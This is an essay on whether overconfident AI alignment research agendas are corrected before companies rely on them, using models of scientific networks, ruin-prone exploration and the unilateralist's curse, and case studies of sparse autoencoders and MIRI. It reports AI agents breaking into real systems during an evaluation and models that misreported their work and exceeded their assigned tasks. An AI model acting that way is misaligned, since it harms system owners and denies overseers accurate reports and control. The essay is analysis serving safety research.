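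Evaluators did observe similar behaviour in simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, with the company's cybersecurity filters turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. These results appeared on 28 September, too late to predict what happened in July, but they suggest that simulations can reveal this kind of fault.

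The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a better example of feedback arriving in time. OpenAI had intended to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its assigned task without asking. But it was less likely to leave a difficult task unfinished, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. The company had not yet investigated what caused the decline.

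This gives some support to both sides. As the pessimists would expect, good behaviour did not fully carry over from one version to the next. But OpenAI found this out by testing the new model before releasing it, which is how Christiano thinks people can learn. The company also held back a product over alignment, though it had a commercial reason to do so, since a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. Christiano worries about faults that don't make a product less useful, such as behaving well only until the model has a chance to seize power.

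The incidents provide very little evidence about that kind of fault. The July agents were apparently trying to understand a scoring system, and none of these models could have taken over the world. The incidents show that capable agents will sometimes break into real systems to complete a task, but not what an agent would do if it knew it had a decisive advantage.

### Agendas ahead of their time

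If the alignment problem changes as AI becomes more capable, results on today's systems, good or bad, are weaker evidence of whether a research agenda will succeed. Suppose a team builds a tool to find plans that a model is concealing. If today's models conceal very little, the tool will find almost nothing, and an easier method that trains away visible misbehaviour will look better. The team may still be right that people will need the tool later, but a team whose tool doesn't work would also find nothing and could make the same claim.

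Success is just as hard to interpret. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* notes that people still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works well for steering current models, is a hopeful sign or a dangerous distraction.

A changing problem strengthens the case for continuing to work on unfashionable agendas. In Zollman's model, the better method always stays better, so the group can safely stop using the other one once it knows which is better. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) studies what happens when the answer changes.

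In the model, each person in a society repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is better, but an occasional shock resets which one, with each equally likely. People choose whatever looks best at the moment. Those with strong links see everything the others do and gain, so they all end up choosing the same action. They are then in the trap from premise 1, and nobody notices if the other action becomes better.

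In a society with only strong links, someone tries the other action only by mistake. If shocks occur at rate λ and mistakes at rate ε, the long-run share of people choosing the better action is at most

1/2 + ε / [2(λ + ε)]

If shocks are 100 times as frequent as mistakes, this is 50.5 percent, barely better than tossing a coin.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that weak links, which pass on information only occasionally, can solve this problem. The best network has one large, closely connected group and some people outside it, each with a weak link to the group. The outsiders don't all switch when the group does, so some of them are usually trying the other action, and the group learns of a change through them. Under certain conditions, the share choosing the better action approaches 100 percent as the society grows and the outsiders become a smaller fraction of it. For example, if 30 people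 out of 1,000 are outsiders, half of them can be wrong and 98.5 percent of the society can still be right. But if two people have only each other to learn from, replacing their strong link with a weak one makes them worse off.

This suggests that a field whose problem keeps changing needs a lasting rather than transient diversity of approaches. Most researchers could work on what helps with present systems, while a few small groups continue with approaches that may matter later and stay in occasional contact with the rest.

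But conditions are easier in the model than in alignment research in two ways. People who compare the two actions immediately and correctly see which is better, and the society survives every change, however long it takes to adapt. A small alignment group might have the right approach for dangerous systems but have no safe way to show it.

The model also works without overconfidence. The outsiders revise their beliefs correctly, and they differ from the main group because they haven't yet heard its news. In the model, each action is equally likely to be the better one after every shock, whereas a bad alignment agenda may never become a good one. A field that funds every unsuccessful agenda in case it becomes a good one will soon run out of money, so it needs some way to choose among them.

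### Telling foresight from excuses

In most fields, researchers eventually learn from experience which approaches to pursue. Yudkowsky describes a familiar cycle in which bright-eyed young scientists ignore the warnings of cynical veterans, fail, and become cynical veterans themselves. If the first major alignment failure kills everyone, no one will survive to learn from it. He advises people to adopt now the doubts they can expect to have later. This is sound advice for people who can predict how experience would change their minds, but it doesn't help them decide which agendas deserve the most doubt. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's views on how research progresses are not grounded in the history of science, and calls several of his other claims wildly overconfident.

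A better way to tell a farsighted agenda from one that merely has an excuse is to check whether it predicts something observable. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which could have been an excuse for the theory's failure. But he calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune very close to that position. He later explained Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, with an unseen planet called Vulcan, which astronomers looked for and never found. The two explanations had the same form, but observers could tell the right one from the wrong one because he had said what they should see.

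An alignment researcher whose agenda fails on present systems can still make predictions about them. If she says her tool will matter once models conceal more, she can predict how its results should differ between existing weak and strong models. She can also predict what new fault the next model will have, and say what result would make her give up the agenda. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* recommends building this kind of track record. Predictions about future models are better evidence than explanations of past ones, because it is easy to fit a theory to known results.

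Suppose her colleagues give her theory a 10 percent chance of being right. She predicts something that has an 80 percent chance of happening if the theory is right and 20 percent if it is wrong. If it happens, they should raise their estimate to 31 percent, and after three independent successes they should be at 88 percent. If her first prediction fails, they should drop to about 3 percent. If she instead waits for each result and then explains why it fits her theory, which she could have done for any result, they should stay at 10 percent.

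To count in a researcher's favor, a prediction has to be one that her rivals would not make. Almost everyone expects the next model to be more capable, so no agenda gains much when it is. But someone who had predicted before the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra would be more deceptive than its predecessor, and had given a reason that rival theories did not share, would have earned some credit.

Yudkowsky and Christiano have disagreed about this kind of evidence as well. Christiano wrote in 2022 that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on Arbital, a website with discussions of AI alignment, that he was nervous about whether their difference of opinion would be testable "before the mission-critical stage".

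If two theories make the same predictions about every system that researchers can safely run, testing those systems won't show which theory is right. Even a theory that has predicted well can fail under new conditions, as Newton's theory of gravity did near the Sun. Successful predictions can therefore justify more confidence in an agenda's account of present systems, but a smaller increase in confidence in its account of dangerous ones. A researcher may still have good reason to work on an agenda that makes no distinctive predictions about present systems, but she has little reason to be sure that it will succeed.

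## When errors cannot be undone

A researcher in Zollman's model who tries the worse method has a few fewer successes but can continue their research. The case for exploration depends on this, because people can learn from a failure only if they can still try something else afterwards.

### Adding a method that can end everything

Suppose Zollman's seven researchers have a third method, C, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. That is far better than A or B, but each trial of C has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that permanently ends all research. The researchers don't know either figure.

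An experiment of 1,000 trials has a 63 percent chance of causing the accident (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If all seven researchers try C in the same round, they have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the next round.

Researchers can learn only from trials that go well, because the first accident ends the trials, and learning this way is slow. To be 95 percent confident that the risk of an accident in each trial is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without an accident. If the risk is exactly one in 1,000, they have only a 5 percent chance of completing that many without one.

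The danger also changes which mistake matters most. In the original model, the most important mistake was underrating a method. Now someone who underrates C only misses some extra successes, while someone who overrates it may end everyone's work. Six cautious colleagues can't protect the group from one stubborn supporter of C, whose stubbornness might have helped them in the original model.

Small losses can also add up to a permanent one. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a gambler who must stop for good when a limited budget runs out. In an ordinary bandit problem, a good strategy's average shortfall compared with always playing the best machine shrinks towards zero. Riou and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee this when ruin is possible.

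For example, suppose the gambler starts with three coins and wins or loses one on each play. If she begins with a machine that wins 60 percent of the time, she has a 6 percent chance of losing all three coins in her first three plays. If she begins by exploring one that wins 40 percent of the time, the chance is 22 percent. A gambler who could be ruined should therefore start with whatever already looks good and explore later, even though the usual advice is to explore early, when there is most time to use what you learn.

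### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a more general result about exploration in dangerous worlds. Their agent chooses an action at each step, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nothing guarantees that it can recover from a mistake.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its prospects eventually approach the best that any agent could achieve from its position, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This standard is modest in one respect. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap can still meet it, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

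The theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, since losing that ability in the real world would mean losing a great many other abilities. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous.

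The proof has four main steps.

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 12 times and never tries it again.
2. In some possible world, everything so far would have looked exactly the same, but a 13th attempt would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that must do well in every computable world can't ignore that possibility, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after the 13th attempt, and after every later one.
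4. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero. With ε at 1 percent, it is 37 percent after 100 attempts and under 1 percent after 500.

The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for every existing agent of this kind even without the assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach optimal behaviour only on average.

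The theorem doesn't say how soon the agent comes to harm, and an agent can avoid that harm by accepting a weaker guarantee. An agent that maximises its expected reward, for example, may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

The theorem shows the danger of stretching premise 1 into a rule that a community should never permanently give up on anything. Ulcer researchers could always have looked for bacteria one more time without risking disaster. But if each new attempt could be fatal, the possibility that the next one will succeed isn't enough reason to make it. The theorem doesn't mean that a research field is bound to end in disaster, because a field doesn't have to succeed in every conceivable world.

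### Asking instead of trying

An agent can avoid some dangerous experiments by asking someone who already knows the answer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why asking is necessary with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. If the agent can only find out by choosing, no learning method can help it.

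In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent has a mentor. On each round, the agent can act on its own judgement or ask what the mentor would do. The aim is to avoid catastrophe over all the rounds while asking less and less often.

The paper first shows that if the share of rounds on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

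The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. First, an action that the mentor considers safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. Second, the mentor's behaviour must be simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent then follows its own judgement in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds on which it asks approaches zero. Its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor also approaches zero, which makes the agent safe only if the mentor is safe.

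The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also seek high rewards. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. The agent may also take a very long time to become independent of the mentor. The limit on requests for help grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, that allows more than 500,000 requests in the first million steps.

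A more basic problem for alignment researchers is that nobody has experience running a superintelligent system safely. A human mentor could advise against running one, and an agent that followed this advice would be safe but gain nothing from the system. The algorithms pass on existing knowledge, but alignment researchers are still trying to learn how to run such a system safely. The assumption about similar situations may also fail if a small increase in an AI system's abilities suddenly makes new kinds of harm possible.

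Plaut and colleagues mention that people can also learn from serious harm they survive, though their model leaves this out. For example, someone who survives serious food poisoning may take more care with food in future. The AI break-ins of 2026 were a similar case for alignment, since they did real harm but left people able to respond.

### How sure is sure enough

Alignment researchers can explore many ideas without risking a fatal error, because they can pursue an agenda for years before anyone relies on it. Overconfidence does much less harm during this exploration than it can once people rely on the result.

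Suppose a company gains 1 if it relies on a sound agenda, loses 99 if it relies on an unsound one, and gets 0 if it holds off. If p is the probability that the agenda is sound, relying on it brings an average of

p − 99(1 − p) = 100p − 99

Relying on the agenda has a positive expected payoff only if p is above 99 percent. If the evidence supports 90 percent, relying on it loses 9 on average. But an executive who believes p is 99.5 percent expects to gain 0.5, so she goes ahead.

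More generally, if the gain is G and the loss is L, the company needs a confidence above L / (G + L).

| Loss if the agenda is unsound (gain of 1 if sound) | Confidence needed | Average result at a true 90% | Does someone who believes 99.5% go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.8 | Yes |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| 99 | 99% | −9 | Yes |
| 999 | 99.9% | −99 | No |

The executive's overconfidence matters when the threshold lies between what the evidence supports and what she believes. If the loss were 1, the evidence would justify going ahead anyway, and if it were 999, she would hold off despite her overconfidence.

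Suppose a researcher makes the same error when choosing what to work on. She believes an agenda is 99.5 percent likely to be sound, when the right figure is 90 percent, so she chooses it over one that is 95 percent likely to be sound. If a sound agenda yields a result worth 1, she loses 0.05 on average by choosing wrongly. Even if the other agenda had been certain to be sound, she would have lost only 0.1 on average, compared with the company's 9.

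Pursuing an agenda also requires a different kind of judgement from relying on one. A researcher only has to pick the best use of her time, so if she overrates every agenda by the same amount, she will still choose the right one. A company that overrates every agenda may rely on one when it should have relied on none.

Confidence of 99 percent is hard to justify. Moving from 90 to 99 percent means multiplying the odds by 11, which takes about 30 independent results on average with the weak tests from the earlier example. If the tests share an assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, as the ten papers did, favourable results can multiply the odds by at most 5. The company can't get beyond 97.8 percent, however many tests it runs.

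A convincing safety argument can also contain an ordinary mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Flaws in published research are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in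 which about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly small ones.

In the company's case, suppose a safety argument puts the risk that the agenda is unsound at 0.1 percent. If the argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 30 percent when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about 1.6 percent. That is too high for a company that needs 99 percent confidence. If a second, equally reliable argument could fail only for unrelated reasons, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 400, and the overall risk would fall to under 0.2 percent.

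This reasoning might seem to forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a loss large enough to push the threshold above any achievable confidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, replies that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny. The company's one in ten chance of a loss isn't tiny either.

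### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even cautious developers can be dangerous if there are enough of them. Suppose ten developers each consider running an unsafe system, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twenty developers, it is about 64 percent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that if any member of a group can take an action alone, the group will take it too often, even if everyone acts for the common good. This is because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one. He reportedly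 said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Differences of opinion therefore help a community that is choosing what to study, because an optimist can keep working on an idea while others test the alternatives. But they are harmful when one person's decision to rely on an idea can hurt everyone, because the optimist then decides for the whole group. If one of the ten developers is overconfident and has a 30 percent chance of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it rises from 40 to 56 percent.

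The 40 percent figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. If they all trust the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance that anyone makes the mistake then falls towards 5 percent, but when it happens, all ten may go ahead.

Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse by setting a higher bar for acting when others could also act. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each developer makes an imperfect estimate of how good or bad an action would be. If only one developer can act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. If two can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, since agents who allow for their own fallibility mostly escape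 it. Overconfident developers seem the least likely to make that allowance.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people "comply in action, defy in thought", deferring to the group in what they do while keeping their own opinions. This fits the distinction between pursuit and reliance, because a researcher can keep believing in her agenda and working on it while letting others decide whether anyone should rely on it.

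*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may not support their advice. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have opposed it. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also think that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good.

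But we can learn little about AI deployment from a good record for mavericks in general. Marshall, a maverick, risked his own stomach when he drank the bacteria. If he had been wrong about ulcers, other doctors could have ignored him.

### When research does permanent harm

Overconfident research does little harm only if there is time to try something else. Suppose that in ten years a company will rely on whatever alignment method exists, and that the field can develop only one agenda by then. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 99, choosing an agenda with a 90 percent chance of being sound over one with a 95 percent chance lowers the expected value by 5 (0.05 × 100). That is more than half the expected loss from the executive's mistake, although the field has only chosen what to study.

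One researcher among 200 is responsible for perhaps a two-hundredth of this, or 0.025, so an overconfident individual still does little harm by choosing the wrong topic. The loss is large only if most of the field shares her error, and in that case the field lacks the diversity that would justify overconfidence.

Research can also encourage other people to build dangerous systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from alignment research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. A promising research agenda might likewise persuade a company to train a more capable system than it would otherwise have dared to.

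The researcher's confidence can have the same effect. If an executive takes her word that an agenda is 99.5 percent likely to be sound, the loss from her error rises from 0.05 to 9, even though she has only done research. Her overconfidence does little harm only if the people who decide whether to rely on the agenda form their own estimates.

Some experiments also rely on safeguards from the start. When OpenAI ran the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, it relied on its barriers to contain the agents. Anyone who runs a capable system to study it needs enough confidence in the safeguards to justify risking the harm it could do, whatever they think of the research agenda they are testing.

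### What caution costs

If the company holds off, people may die of diseases that a more capable AI system could have helped to cure, and those deaths can't be undone either. A less careful developer may also build such a system first. The discussion so far has left out these risks.

If waiting loses w, relying on the agenda is better when 100p − 99 is greater than −w, so the confidence needed falls to (99 − w) / 100. When w is 5, that is 94 percent. The executive whose agenda has a true 90 percent chance should still wait, though relying on it by mistake now leaves her 4 worse off than waiting, rather than 9. If w is above 9, she is right to rely on it.

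The unilateralist's curse can also work against a good system. Bostrom and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same when any member of a group can block an action. If ten regulators each have a veto and an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will block it.

Much therefore depends on what a delay would achieve. A company that holds off this year can usually go ahead next year, but it can't undo a catastrophe. If researchers use the year to run better tests, the delay may be worthwhile. If they learn nothing, or if a more reckless company takes the lead, it may leave everyone worse off.

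Serious harm from waiting is a reason to accept a lower threshold, but not to believe that an agenda is more likely to work. A company that openly lowers its threshold from 99 to 94 percent has to say how much harm it thinks waiting would do, and other people can dispute that estimate. An executive who overestimates the agenda's chances can take a much larger risk without realising that she has accepted more risk to avoid delay.

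## Would an overconfident alignment agenda be corrected in time?

An executive who overrates an alignment agenda does no harm if she discovers the mistake before she acts on the agenda. Ulcer medicine had no deadline, so even a correction that took ten years was valuable. But a company that plans to rely on an agenda when it releases its next system needs the correction before then.

### Who has to change course

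An overrated agenda can lose support in three ways. Researchers who believe in it can change their minds, the field can move people and money to other work, and developers can stop relying on it. Each can happen without the others. For example, a researcher may lose faith in her agenda but keep her grant, or a developer may drop a method that its inventor still defends.

Zollman counts a simulated group as successful only if every member ends up favouring the better method. That makes sense in his model because members always use the method they favour, so a doctor who still favours the acid theory would still be giving her patients antacids.

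In alignment research, working on an agenda is separate from relying on it. Suppose six of seven researchers give up an unsound agenda, and the seventh works on it for the rest of her career. Zollman would count this group as a failure, but she endangers nobody as long as no developer relies on her work. He would count the group as a success if all seven gave it up, even if a company went on relying on it. Safety requires unanimity among developers rather than researchers, because every company that could cause a catastrophe has to stop relying on the unsound agenda.

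A developer should also need much less evidence to stop than a researcher needs to give up. Suppose an executive at the company that requires 99 percent confidence is 99.5 percent sure that an agenda is sound. Her odds are 199 to 1, and she should hold off once they fall below 99 to 1. One failure on the strong test from the earlier example is enough, because it divides her odds by 3. On the weak test, she needs two more failures than passes. A researcher who starts out just as sure, and will leave the agenda when her confidence falls to 20 percent, needs seven more failures than passes on the strong test, or seventeen more on the weak one.

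A company that stops this readily will sometimes stop a sound agenda, because sound agendas fail the strong test a quarter of the time. The executive also has to take the failure seriously, and if she is overconfident, she may decide instead that the test was badly designed.

### From tests to years

Nobody knows how many informative tests an alignment agenda gets in a year. Suppose it gets six, which is generous if the tests have to be independent. At that rate, the average numbers of tests needed to expose an unsound agenda imply the following waits.

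| Who has to change | Strong tests | Wait | Weak tests | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, from 99.5% to below 99% | 2 | 4 months | 10 | 20 months |
| Researcher, from 70% to 20% | 4 | 8 months | 28 | nearly 5 years |
| Researcher, from 95% to 20% | 8 | 16 months | 53 | nearly 9 years |

Bad luck can make any of these waits longer. After eight strong tests of an unsound agenda, the researcher who started at 95 percent confidence still has about a one in three chance of being above 20 percent.

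Whether nine years is too long depends on how soon AI systems become dangerous, and forecasts differ by decades. On the fast side, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). People and companies in this business have reasons to expect, or at least announce, fast progress.

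Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, and its median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expects it in 2047. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

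| Date | Time from October 2026 | Tests at six a year | Enough to move the 95% believer to 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | 17 months | 8 | Barely, if the tests are strong |
| October 2032 (Metaculus) | 6 years | 36 | Only if the tests are strong |
| 2050 (median expert) | over 23 years | about 140 | Yes, even if they are weak |

The arrival of automated research is a natural date to worry about, because companies may then begin to rely on AI agents to align the next generation of AI. But none of these dates is a prediction of the first critical try, since an automated researcher might be unable to take over, and a system could be dangerous without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

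If the slow forecasts are right, alignment is not so different from ulcer research, and the field can tolerate some stubborn people even if its tests are poor. Under the fast forecasts, it would need good tests to do so. Researchers would have to run about 37 weak tests a year to complete 53 before March 2028, whereas eight strong ones would serve the same purpose. Inventing a better test may therefore help more than running the existing ones faster.

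### Whether automation shortens the wait

AI agents can already run some tests quickly. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied could test a training method in about 30 minutes, so one agent could run 53 trials in just over a day. But those trials measured how well a method fixed a known fault. An informative test of a whole agenda also requires someone to judge what the result implies about a more dangerous system, and that judgement may be the slow part.

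Suppose each test takes two months, with six weeks spent building and running the experiment and two weeks interpreting the results. If automation reduces the first part to almost nothing, the field can run 24 tests a year, and 53 tests take a little over two years instead of nine. If building and running takes two weeks and interpretation takes six, the same automation allows only eight tests a year, and 53 tests still take more than six years.

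Some evidence suggests that current agents have weak judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and agents are improving quickly. Even if agents learn to judge results well, people will still need a way to check that they do.

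Running more of the new tests doesn't help either if they share a flaw. A thousand automated papers that all rely on the same assumption would make an assessor hardly more confident than the ten papers in the earlier example would.

Automation also brings the first dangerous system closer. If it doubles the speed of both alignment research and AI progress, the field will have time for the same number of tests before that system arrives. If it speeds up capabilities more, as Chen and colleagues fear, the field will have time for fewer tests than it would without automation.

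### Seventeen months of sparse autoencoders

This arithmetic depends on guesses, but two research groups have described their own corrections in enough detail to show how long they took.

One example comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. A single neuron in a language model may respond to unrelated things, such as academic citations and Korean text, so researchers learn little from studying neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a large set of patterns, using only a few at once. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or feature, would correspond to something a person could understand.

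In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that this had worked on a small model. The researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, representing things such as DNA sequences and legal language. A human evaluator found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which. In a summary for the public, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic said it felt for the first time that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

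Other researchers took up the idea enthusiastically. By April 2024, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had two main goals, scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying the basic science behind them (Nanda, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, 2024). A researcher commenting on *Towards Monosemanticity* called the technique one of the most important developments in the field in the past year or so, and said it had shaped their own work.

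It was hard to know whether the approach worked because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team explain, nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the results against. For much of 2024 the team instead measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the model's activity with a given number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's researchers say they could not tell what a better score meant. They feel that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, they learned little about whether the approach would deliver what they had hoped.

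Smith and colleagues then tried a task with a right answer, detecting harmful requests. They tested their detectors on requests disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was almost perfect. They had expected a detector based on a few understandable features to be harder to fool than the probe, but one that used a single feature couldn't even fit its training examples. One that used about 20 could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

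The result was not decisive, and Smith and colleagues say it would not have changed their plans by itself. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could have been working as intended. But other groups had also got poor results on tasks such as making a model forget something. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the technique were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where it beat simpler methods.

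Nanda's team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) dates the announcement to March 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's paper and 11 months after Nanda described the team's goals. By 1 December 2025, when Nanda gave a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team had also turned away from the larger goal of completely reverse-engineering a model.

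The team blames its slow progress on "significant tactical errors", mainly its choice of what to measure. With a better test, it might have changed course months earlier even if it had started out just as confident. This supports the arithmetic above, in which the strength of the tests matters more than the strength of the prior.

In April 2025, a month after the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability and was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to AI Frontiers. He was writing about the whole subject rather than one technique, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. Still, people who had seen much the same evidence were choosing different research directions.

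### MIRI's change of mind

The other correction happened at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, and concerned an agenda that was much harder to test.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had expected. That year the organisation began a new research programme, which Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described in *2018 Update* (2018). Nearly all modern AI models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce a model's errors and produces a system that is hard to understand. MIRI wanted entirely new foundations for AI, designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align.

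Soares wrote in November 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some staff hoped it would eventually open up ways to attack the entire list of basic alignment problems. But MIRI no longer published its results by default, and he acknowledged that for the time being its progress had to be judged mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from practical demonstrations.

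A year later, MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wrote this 25 months after his confident statement and over three years after the work began.

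No experiment had refuted the idea. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, and he still had some hope for the theory. He favored abandoning the work largely because alignment research has a deadline, and he argued that a project moving too slowly is worth dropping for one that might finish in time.

Luck may also have helped, since the correction might have come later without the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, much of MIRI's research staff moved out of Berkeley and lived together in quieter places. MIRI says that this gave them shorter feedback cycles and led them to change direction more often, and that leaving the 2017 programme was the biggest such change.

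The researchers' plans changed more than MIRI's budget did. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others looked for something new. But MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. An organisation with loyal donors can drop its main agenda and keep most of its budget. This makes it freer to admit failure, but it also means that funders can't be counted on to make it do so.

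Giving up one agenda also did not show MIRI which to adopt instead. Its leaders remained as pessimistic as before about most other people's proposals, and MIRI's later account of its history describes several years of reorienting and exploring different options.

| | Sparse autoencoders | MIRI's 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Confident claim | The next main obstacle is engineering, not science (Anthropic, October 2023) | Nobody at MIRI expects the research to die soon (Soares, November 2018) |
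| Contrary evidence | Simpler methods did better on practical tasks | Slow progress and few concrete results |
| Who changed course | A team at Google DeepMind | MIRI's leaders and research staff |
| Lag | 17 months | 25 months |

### The missing vindication

In both cases, people gave up. The argument for useful overconfidence needs cases where most researchers doubted an agenda, a few kept working on it, and the evidence later proved those few right. A clear example from alignment research is hard to find.

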